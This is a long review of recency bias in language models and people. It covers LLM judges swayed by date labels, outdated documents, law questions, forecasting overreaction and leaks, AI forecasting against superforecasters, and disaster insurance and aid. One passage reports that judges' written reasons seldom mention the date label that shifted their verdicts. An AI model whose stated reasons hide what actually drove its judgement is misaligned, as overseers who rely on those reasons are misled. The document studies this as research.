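|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |

Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the first text only when it carries the newer label, and *b* the share in which it does so only when the text carries the older label. Then

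shift = *a* − *b*

Arbitrary reversals add about equally to *a* and *b*, so they cancel out. GPT-4o must have changed at least 30 of its 100 verdicts on factual answers in favour of the newer label. It chose the first story 61% of the time even when the label was 1950, perhaps because it favours whatever comes first. That preference applies to both columns, so the design removes its effect. Gemini's shift on the stories is a net change of four pairs, which is too few to mean much.

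Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 70B. All six favoured the 2025 label. The shifts ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku, both on the stories.

The same researchers tried labels for the author's gender, which moved verdicts by no more than about 6 points in either direction. That is a rough measure of how much verdicts can shift by chance, and only Gemini's 9-point shift is close to it. Developers may have trained models to disregard gender in particular, but labels calling an author educated or uneducated moved one judge by 74 points. The judges therefore seem to respond to several kinds of label that suggest quality, including the date.

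The judges also gave a short reason for each verdict, but anyone who checked only those reasons would have missed most of the preference. On the factual answers, four of the six judges never mentioned the date, while Gemma 3 mentioned it in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%. On the stories, no judge mentioned it in more than 5% of its reasons. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 still shifted by 37 and 32 points on the factual answers, so mentioning the date did not go with a smaller effect.

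### When is a date fair evidence?

A newer date is good evidence when the answer to a question may have changed. Suppose that a fact has a probability *c* of changing in any year. A document that was correct *y* years ago is then still correct with probability

(1 − *c*)^*y*

If 15% of athletes change teams each year, a ten-year-old page about an athlete's team has about a 20% chance of still being right. If accepted explanations in science change at only 0.5% a year, an explanation from 1950 has about a 69% chance of still holding. These estimates ignore the small chance that a fact changes and then changes back. A judge that can't tell which of two explanations is correct therefore has some reason to choose the newer one. But the date adds little if the judge can see from the text which is better.

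The formula doesn't apply to stories, because their plot and style don't go out of date. If anything, a story that people still read after 75 years has better evidence of its quality than a new one. Five of the six judges shifted less on the stories than on the factual answers, which is at least partly consistent with this distinction. GPT-4o shifted 16 points on the stories and 30 on the factual answers, and Llama 3 shifted 14 and 37. But any sizeable shift on the stories is hard to defend, and Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift can't be justified on these grounds.

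The factual answers came from Reddit, which did not exist in 1950, and some of them probably mention things that didn't exist then either. A judge could also mark down an answer labeled 1950 because the date contradicts the text, not because the date is old. Labels of 2005 and 2025 would reduce this problem.

Age is only a rough guide to whether advice still applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) presents 50 cases in which official sources show when a recommendation stopped applying. The researchers gave four open models the same old document and question twice, with an evaluation date before the change and one after it. The dates alone changed the answers slightly. When the researchers also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

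Ahmed and colleagues also found models relying too much on old text. After reading one outdated document, with no instruction to follow it, a Llama model reversed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model reversed 37%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document. A model that strongly preferred newer information would have kept its own up-to-date answers. A document that a model has just read can evidently outweigh what it learned in training, even when the document is older.

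### Questions about past law

Courts usually decide a case by the law in force when the events happened, so a preference for the newest text can produce a wrong answer. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who orders a blood test for a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the rule that lets police order such tests themselves took effect only that August, but under the current statute it would wrongly appear lawful.

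Prior and colleagues had a model write such questions from old versions of six German statutes, and legal experts threw out more than half of them. Of the 312 that remained, 197 depended on past law and the rest on changes made after the models' training cutoffs. The researchers tried several ways of giving models the law. In the most direct, a program reads the date of the events from the question and lets the model see only the versions of the statutes in force on that date. The table gives the share of fully correct outcomes on the 113 questions about a single past provision. In the last column, the model picked paragraphs from the statute's table of contents.

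| Model | No documents | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44% |

Many questions have yes-or-no answers, which a guess gets right about half the time, and some of these scores are no better than guessing. Filtering by date still helped all three models, and in a separate check on some of the questions, removing the filter lowered accuracy substantially.

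The researchers looked for recency bias by comparing questions set before and after October 30, 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. No other set-up showed a significant difference. The researchers suspect that search tools favour fresh pages and so return the current version of a statute, but they call their evidence for recency bias "mixed". That seems right, because a gap in accuracy does not show that a model chose newer text, and old versions of a law may be harder to find online.

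For questions about cars, *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the median page cited by AI answer engines was 148 to 217 days old, compared with 493 days for Google. The models may have chosen newer pages, or their search programs may have offered them newer ones. The comparison also leaves out pages without a readable date.

### Do judges check that a document is still current?

An LLM judge that checks another model's sources should notice when a newer document has replaced the one cited, but should not object to a document merely because it is old. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges do both, using internet standards, whose publisher records which document replaced which. They wrote 48 answers citing a replaced standard and two sets of 48 correct answers that also cited an older document. In one of the correct sets, the question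 concerned a date before the replacement existed. In the other, a newer document had amended the older one but left it in force. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents.

| Judge | Replaced documents caught | False alarms: valid on the date in question | False alarms: amended but in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
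| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

A judge that simply preferred newer documents would have raised false alarms on nearly all the correct answers. An open model in the pilot study flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date in question, but these four judges rarely did. Their false alarms on amended documents come closest to recency bias, but some are defensible because a few of the amendments introduced a new version of the standard. Every amended document that a judge wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the newer one, so the judges may have assumed from the similar titles that the newer document replaced the older one.

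The judges did much worse when they were also given an incomplete record of replacements. Shah and colleagues removed half of the links, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. Of those 24, the number caught fell from 23 to 1 for Gemini, from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, from 17 to 9 for Claude and from 13 to none for Gemma. Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for all of them except Gemma. These errors favour old documents, and they occur because the judges trust the record over the dates and texts they are given.

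### The newest models

The best evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 comes from *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), which tested models with two versions of the same Wikipedia page. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025. The older version of his page listed the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one listed the Boston Bruins. Each version carried its true revision date and a collection date, the day a program supposedly fetched the copy. The collection date doesn't show how current the text is, because a program can fetch an old copy at any time.

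The researchers gave one version a collection date of July 16 and the other July 17, and then swapped the dates. When the old version carried the date in the question, accuracy on 595 pages fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. Telling the models to disregard collection dates hardly helped.

The models favored the date that matched the question, not the newest date. In the harmful arrangement, they turned to the older version of the page, which had the matching date, even though the newer version had the later collection date. When the mismatched date was one day earlier instead of one day later, accuracy still fell by 29 to 40 points. Swapping two dates that were both months after the question changed accuracy by about 6 points at most.

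GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were far less sensitive. On 128 pages, the swap lowered their accuracy by no more than 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. At high effort, both answered every question about invented facts correctly. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points on these questions, mostly because its answers were longer or hedged. It gave the outdated answer alone in just one of 256 responses.

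It isn't clear whether the newest models do better because they reason before answering. Among open models, turning on reasoning cut Qwen3.5's loss from 30 points to 11, but Nemotron-3-Nano lost 52 points even while reasoning. Oh and colleagues could not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 with reasoning off, because neither has that setting. Nobody seems to have tried the swap of 1950 and 2025 on these two models, so although they resist a misleading collection date, it is unknown whether a 1950 label would make them less likely to choose a story.

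## Does recent news distort forecasts made by people and by models?

News distorts a forecast when it moves the forecast further than it should. Forecasts are easier to check than rankings of historical events, because the outcome eventually becomes known. In tests so far, people and some language models overreact to the latest figure in a series of numbers. Results are mixed when models forecast from news articles. The best AI systems, which read the news, now forecast about as well as the best people.

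### From 5% to 14%

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Suppose 5% of governments of a certain type fall within a year, and a minister resigns in 60% of those that fall and 20% of those that survive. Of 1,000 such governments, 50 will fall, 30 of them after a resignation, and 950 will survive, 190 of them with a resignation. The chance of a fall after a resignation is therefore 30 in 220, or about 14%.

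A forecaster can give the news too much or too little weight. If *w* is that weight, the odds form of Bayes's rule becomes

odds after = odds before × (Bayes factor)^*w*

where the Bayes factor here is 3 and the correct *w* is 1. A forecaster can also overreact while judging each article correctly. If three newspapers report the same resignation and the forecaster counts each report as separate evidence, the odds rise 27-fold and the forecast reaches 59%.

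Researchers usually measure the damage with the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a forecast *f* between 0 and 1, and an outcome *o* that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(*f* − *o*)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is

*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

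The first term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the forecaster's own error.

| Treatment of the resignation | *w* | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 5% | 0.125 |
| Underreacts | 0.5 | 8% | 0.121 |
| Weighs it correctly | 1 | 14% | 0.118 |
| Overreacts | 2 | 32% | 0.152 |
| Forgets the base rate | – | 75% | 0.494 |

Ignoring the news in this case reduces accuracy very little, while forgetting the base rate makes the forecast badly wrong. This is typical of rare events, and most questions in forecasting contests are about things that don't happen.

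A forecaster who always leans towards "no" can get a misleadingly good Brier score. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, found that Google's PaLM 2 tended to guess that most events would not happen. They proposed separately scoring the events that happened and those that didn't, then averaging the two scores. On that measure, someone who always answers 5% gets 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

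### Investors and the last few months

Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer showed in 2014 that investors expect higher returns after the stock market has done well. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) cites their work among several studies in which investors give recent returns too much weight compared with distant ones. Personal experience has a similar effect over a longer period. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that Americans who had lived through poor stock returns took less financial risk, and that recent years affected them more than distant ones.

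Zhi Da, Xing Huang and Lawrence Jin tested whether people are right to expect stock gains to continue. They used contests on the website Forcerank, where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do the following week. The players favoured stocks that had risen in any of the previous 12 weeks, and gave the most weight to the latest week. But stocks that had risen recently tended to fall back slightly, so the players were wrong about the direction as well as the size of the effect.

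An experiment can make the right answer exact. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, describe one from 2023 by Afrouzi and others, in which people saw 40 values of a series and then repeatedly forecast the next two. Each value followed the rule

next value = *ρ* × current value + random noise

People overreacted most when *ρ* was 0, where the current value is useless for predicting the next one, and least when *ρ* was 1, where the current value is the best possible forecast. They apparently failed to allow for how little the current value could help them predict the next one.

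Skilled forecasters may be less swayed by recent news. The firm Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how markets swung when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The firm has a commercial reason to choose a favorable case, and one case can't show how often superforecasters are right to leave their forecasts largely unchanged.

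### Models extrapolate too

Chen and colleagues entered ChatGPT-4 in the same stock-ranking contests. They gave it 12 weeks of returns for each of the ten stocks, without company names so that it could not recall what happened next. Like the human players, it gave positive weight to past returns and the most weight to the latest week, and the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse afterward. It made the same mistake when it saw price charts instead of numbers. Unlike the human players, it responded more to recent gains than to recent losses.

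The bias appeared in models from two companies. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude to forecast the whole market, both gave the most weight to recent returns, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.78.

Those results date from 2024, but at least one later model behaved the same way. Gao and colleagues ran the number-series experiment on Qwen3-32B and compared the model's errors with its revisions, the changes it made to its forecast of the same future value after seeing one more number. If a forecaster weighs each number correctly, its revisions don't predict its errors. But when *ρ* was 0, the outcome fell short of the model's revised forecast by an average of 0.46 points for every point the model had added. The shortfall was still 0.26 points when *ρ* was 1.

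Qwen3-32B also gave the latest month the most weight when it forecast returns for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Instructions to reason more carefully did little to reduce this bias, but further training on sounder forecasts largely removed it. This is the best evidence of recency bias in models' forecasts, because the researchers knew the right answer and gave the model only numbers.

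News might help if it let a model tell which price changes will last. In a preregistered test, *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) compared each share's price change on one day with its change over the following week. Models read the day's news and estimated how large a price change it justified. If the estimates were good, the justified part of the change should have lasted and the rest should have reversed. The justified part did not last as expected, and in every model the reversal of the rest was too weak to distinguish from chance. So the models could not tell when recent information deserved its weight, which is a different problem from always giving it too much.

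### Ten news snippets

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, claim most directly that news gives models a recency bias. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and filtered out trivial ones such as daily coin flips. They then chose 150 questions, 25 in each of six categories, and asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence level. Each model answered once with only the question and its date, and once when also given up to ten news snippets from before that date.

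Each category has 100 answers, 25 from each of the four models. The table gives the number that were right.

| Category | Without news | With news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 | +12 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | +7 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | −14 |
| All | 382 of 600 | 373 of 600 | −9 |

News improved forecasts in finance and worsened them in entertainment and technology, but it made almost no difference overall. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, got five more answers right with news than without and did not do worse in any category.

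The results for single models are less reliable than they look, because each model answered only 25 questions in a category and one answer changes its accuracy by four points. When DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% in entertainment, it gave seven fewer correct answers. In 18 of the 24 combinations of model and category, the difference was three answers or fewer.

Pooling the four models' answers doesn't solve this, because the models saw the same questions and probably made similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the four models' errors were as strongly correlated, 100 answers would give only about as much information as 30 independent ones, and a few questions that misled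 every model could explain most of the fall in entertainment.

The Brier scores are not reliable evidence either. On geopolitics questions without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 correctly, but its score was 0.40. A right answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so its average could not have exceeded 0.34 if its probabilities had matched its answers. The researchers' program may sometimes have treated a model's confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

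### Was the S&P 500 forecast biased?

Karkar and Chopra illustrate recency bias with a question from June 11, 2025, on whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. The correct answer was no. The model gave a 34% chance and answered no without news, but gave 54% and answered yes when it was shown news. They conclude that the latest headlines overrode a sound earlier judgement.

The model's published reasoning suggests another explanation. Without news, the model did not know the level of the index, so it estimated a 10% chance if the index stood at 5,800, 25% to 40% if it stood between 5,900 and 5,980, and 50% to 65% if it had already reached 6,000. The news snippets then reported that the index had returned to 6,000. The new forecast of 54% is within the range the model had already given for that case.

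The news affected the forecast as it should have, but the model overestimated how often the index gains about 0.8% in two days, the rise it needed. The model's forecast with news assumed such gains were common. If the index typically moves by about 1% a day, the chance of one is only about 28%.

In another example, Karkar and Chopra write that headlines about rising tariffs changed a model's answer from no to yes on whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. But in the full record they publish, the model answers no both times, and the probability it gives to yes rises from 12% to 42%. Some rise was reasonable, since tariffs had already reached as much as 145%, according to the snippets.

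In a third case, the model mistook a question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, for one about the Mid-America Trucking Show because the search had returned articles about the show. This was a retrieval error, unrelated to dates. Karkar and Chopra name three types of mistake (recency bias, rumour overweighting and definition drift) but don't count how often each occurred. They compared forecasts made with and without news, but didn't compare newer news with older news, as a date-label test would.

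### Too much or too little?

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used a larger sample of 500 questions, though its models were small. Only 15% of the events happened. Without news, Qwen2.5-7B forecast 33% on average and had a Brier score of 0.159. With articles from the previous 60 days, its average forecast rose to 49% and its score worsened to 0.250. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than either.

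The news made the model slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but it made the forecasts worse overall by raising nearly all of them. The squared gap between the average forecast and the 15% base rate rose from 0.032 to 0.116, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the worsening. Journalists write about things that may be about to happen and seldom report that nothing is going on, so a forecaster who takes every relevant article as support for "yes" will overestimate. The more articles the models retrieved, the higher their forecasts, much like the forecaster who counted one resignation three times.

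Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, concluded the opposite, that models change their forecasts too little. They paired Metaculus questions with 1,613 news items and compared how far each of six small models and the site's human forecasters moved. The models' confidence rose, fell or stayed still along with the human forecast in at most 35% of cases, about what random guessing among the three would achieve. When asked directly which way the news pointed, the best model was right 49% of the time.

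That model did worse, at 44%, when it received every earlier update in date order as well as the latest one. A strong recency bias would have led it to largely ignore all but the latest update. The models may have seemed slow to react partly because they gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change smaller than about ten percentage points, and human forecasts often move by less. Yuan and colleagues also measured agreement with the human forecasters, who may themselves overreact to news.

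### Misremembering the past

A forecaster can weigh the news correctly and still go wrong by starting from the wrong base rate. Someone who remembers 20% of comparable governments falling, when only 5% did, will forecast 43% after the resignation instead of 14%.

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, studied whether such memory errors are associated with bad forecasts in Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to recall the outcomes of 1,300 past prediction markets, then to forecast 1,350 unresolved ones without access to news. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past markets and counted how many the model had recalled correctly, recalled incorrectly or not recognised.

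Models forecast worst on questions for which they had misremembered similar past markets. Each additional false memory among the ten past markets went with an increase of about 0.02 in the forecast's squared error, compared with about 0.007 for each market the model didn't remember. So misremembering a market seems to hurt accuracy about three times as much as not remembering it.

The study doesn't prove that false memories cause the bad forecasts, because thin coverage of a subject in the training text could produce both. The researchers had no outcomes to check the forecasts against, so they measured the distance from the market price. By that measure, a model that correctly disagreed with the market would count as wrong. Even so, the study suggests a source of error unrelated to recent news.

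### When the answer leaks into the test

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that are already over. But the results can be misleading if a model already knows what happened, which is called lookahead bias, or if a search program returns an article published after the event. Karkar and Chopra set a date limit on their searches but still found such articles among the snippets, and removed them.

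Both kinds of leak can hide an overreaction to news. A model that has memorized the outcome can answer correctly despite a misleading article. For example, misleading news might change 20% of a model's answers when it hasn't memorized the outcome and none when it has. If the model has memorized 27% of the outcomes, the measured rate would be under 15%. An article written after the event can reveal the outcome, which makes news seem more helpful for forecasting than it is.

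The 27% figure comes from Spiro, who flagged a question as likely leaked if all three models were correct and more than 95% sure. Without these questions, the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25. The true share of leaks is probably smaller, because some flagged questions were just easy. On the flagged questions, the human forecasters' Brier score works out at about 0.04, less than half their score on the others.

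Researchers often tell a model to use only information from before a certain date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, point out that this assumes the model knows the order of events. They had GPT-4.1 sort events whose years it had already given correctly. It put five events in the right order in 45% of trials, ten events in 10%, and twenty in none. GPT-5 sorted lists perfectly when it reasoned at length, but sorting events correctly doesn't show that a model can disregard the later ones.

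The Metaculus review *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leaks as one reason to doubt claims that models beat the best human forecasters when those claims rest on past events. The surest way to avoid leaks is to ask about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this, and Epoch AI says this is why training text can't contaminate it.

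### How good are the best systems now?

AI systems have quickly closed the gap with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that a model the institute ran in October 2025 had a Brier score 0.017 worse than the superforecasters' median. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for up-to-date information and combines forecasts from several models.

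Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions at the same time. These are the AI team's scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of 0 would be a tie.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
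| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference between the professionals and the AI systems in summer 2026 was far too small to show which was better, though four of the ten professionals outscored every AI system. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

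These results limit how large the distortion can be. By the Brier formula, shifting every forecast 13 points away from the true probability adds 0.017 to the score, the whole gap in 2025. A system that matches superforecasters after reading the news can't be overreacting much more than they do, unless it makes up for the error in other ways. The comparison is weaker on ForecastBench than on Metaculus, because ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and answered different questions from today's systems. Good Judgment objects that the systems are no longer competing against live forecasters.

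Some systems may also overreact less to news because they can start from a market price, which already reflects a crowd's judgement of that news. About half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the contest's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Models that the institute ran without the price had a median score of 51.5, and those it ran with the price had a median of 68.1. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's best system scored 76.6.

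The other half of the questions are a better test of extrapolation because they come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and have no betting price to copy. A system that treated the latest change as a trend, as ChatGPT-4 and Qwen3-32B did, should do badly on them. But by July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary results. The best systems evidently control this bias, either on their own or with tools.

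A system with a good average score could still make large errors in the few weeks when the news is dramatic. Comparing errors with revisions would reveal them. Researchers could record each system's forecasts before and after a major event, then check whether outcomes fell short of the forecasts it had raised. The test should include superforecasters, because they may overreact too.

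## Does nearness in time or place distort what gets dealt with first?

Even with an accurate forecast, people may not deal with the biggest problem first, because they also have to be thinking about it when they decide. Flood insurance purchases and foreign aid decisions both follow recent events or news coverage more closely than the risk or the need can explain. Expert rankings of global risks are harder to interpret. Concern about AI systems that choose what to attend to is based mostly on how developers build them and much less on measured mistakes.

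### Insurance after the flood

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flooding, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. The price doesn't depend on whether a home has flooded, and public maps show which properties lie in the flood plain. If purchases jump after a flood, it is therefore probably because people think another flood is more likely than they did before.

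Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed communities in 2,704 counties from 1990 to 2007. In that time, 92% of the counties had a flood serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. Flood insurance policies per person showed no trend before a flood. Compared with the year before the flood, they were 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher a year later. They then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. People reacted as strongly to cheap floods as to expensive ones. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance* (2014), a study of Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also found a rise that quickly faded.

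Some reaction is reasonable, because each flood is evidence of how often floods happen. If a town has had *S* floods in *t* years, a standard rule for learning from such evidence puts the yearly chance at

(*S* + *α*) / (*t* + *α* + *β*)

where *α* and *β* represent what people believed before they had any records. Leave those two out for simplicity, and imagine two towns that each had 8 floods in the past 50 years. This year the river floods only one of them. Its estimate becomes 9/51, or 17.6%, compared with 8/51, or 15.7%, for the other, so it is 12.5% higher. If each town then has one flood in the next nine years, the estimates are 10/60 and 9/60, and the gap is still 11%. People who used all the records would react almost as much after nine years as after one.

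Gallagher's simulations, which used each county's floods since 1958, confirm that this rule fits the purchases badly. The rule fits better if each passing year multiplies a past flood's weight by a number below 1. With an illustrative value of 0.8, only 13% of a flood's effect would remain after nine years.

Flood insurance purchases may fall back because people move, though, rather than because homeowners forget. Newcomers may know only about the floods since they arrived. Gallagher found that a model with realistic migration could match the purchases without any forgetting. The direct evidence is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not differ significantly from those with few.

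The reaction of people who were not flooded is harder to defend. In communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, flood insurance purchases rose by about 3%, a third as much as in the flooded places. Distance from the flood made no difference within a market, even though the Minneapolis market stretches for more than 400 miles. People also reacted just as much when the flooded county's flood history was unlike their own, although such a flood gives them less information about their own risk.

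The neglect of flood risk before and after the jump in insurance purchases is probably a bigger distortion than the jump itself. Most researchers think too few Americans have flood insurance, so a recent flood may bring purchases closer to the right level. But most owners pay 30 to 40% more than their expected losses, which makes going without insurance more defensible. Gallagher assumes that the chance of a flood stayed constant from 1958 to 2007. Where a warming climate is making floods more frequent, recent ones deserve extra weight.

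Voters give governments an incentive to put off preparing for disasters. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) found that Americans reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. The researchers estimate that a dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of later damage.

### Two storms in India

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days after that storm, the US ambassador declared it a disaster, the step that releases American aid.

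Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether news coverage affects which disasters receive US aid. They studied 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002, of which 19% received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. The worst disasters tend to get both coverage and aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would prove little. Instead, they looked for things that push disasters off the news but have nothing to do with need. One was the Olympic Games. The other, which they call news pressure, was the number of minutes evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster.

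A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

These effects can be converted into deaths. In the researchers' estimates, the chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of deaths, and falls by 0.0078 for each minute of news pressure. News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. A disaster at the highest pressure therefore has the same chance of relief as one at the lowest if it kills

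e^(0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42) / 0.0442) = 5.6

times as many people. For a disaster during the Olympics, the ratio is about three.

The ratios are large partly because a tenfold increase in deaths raises the chance of relief by only about 10 percentage points. The ratios are also imprecise, since the margin of error on the effect of news pressure alone allows any ratio from about 1 to about 30.

This shift can't be a reasonable response to new information, because the Olympics provide no evidence of how badly a storm has hurt people in India. Officials may learn something useful about a disaster from news coverage, but if so, the Games leave them worse informed by displacing that coverage. Most relief decisions would have been the same with or without coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points on average, but by around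 70 points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening.

Coverage also depended heavily on the type of disaster. The third column below shows how many people each type of disaster must kill to be as likely to be covered as a volcanic eruption that kills one person, if the country, time of year and number of people affected are the same.

| Disaster | Share on the news | Deaths for equal coverage | Share given US relief |
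|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The paper's introduction gives the last ratio as 40,000 and attributes it to droughts, but the detailed results show that it belongs to food shortages. The estimate is also very rough. The data include only 38 food shortages, and within the margin of error the true ratio could be about 25 times larger or smaller.

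These ratios measure only news coverage. Droughts rarely made the news but received relief more often than earthquakes did, so officials evidently didn't depend on television to learn about them. Slow disasters might have received even more aid if the networks had covered them, but the table doesn't show how much more.

Coverage also depended on place. To get equal coverage, a disaster had to kill 3 times as many people in South and Central America as in Europe, 43 times as many in Asia, 45 times as many in Africa and 91 times as many in the Pacific. Distance alone can't explain this, because Central America is closer to the United States than Europe is. Cultural ties and where reporters are based may matter more.

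The networks were also about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days. An earthquake in Peru is almost no evidence of how much damage one in Turkey did, so this looks like a recency bias in what editors consider newsworthy.

### How experts rank the risk of a pandemic

Recent events also seem to affect how the leaders and experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey rank global risks. Infectious disease ranked second by impact in 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, according to StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk*. In the survey published in January 2020, as COVID-19 was starting to spread, it ranked tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. A year later, it ranked first by impact in the World Economic Forum's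 *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021), and 58% of respondents called it a critical threat within two years.

It then fell almost as quickly. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* placed it near the bottom of the list, and the *Global Risks Report 2026* ranked it 27th of 33 risks over the next two years and 22nd over the next ten. During the pandemic, Børge Brende, the Forum's president, said of its low ranking before the outbreak, "It is human nature to feel most threatened by what feels closest."

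The rise in 2021 was reasonable because COVID-19 had already killed more than two million people and was a critical threat at the time. Part of the fall is reasonable too, because that emergency ended, but its end is little help in predicting when the next pandemic will begin.

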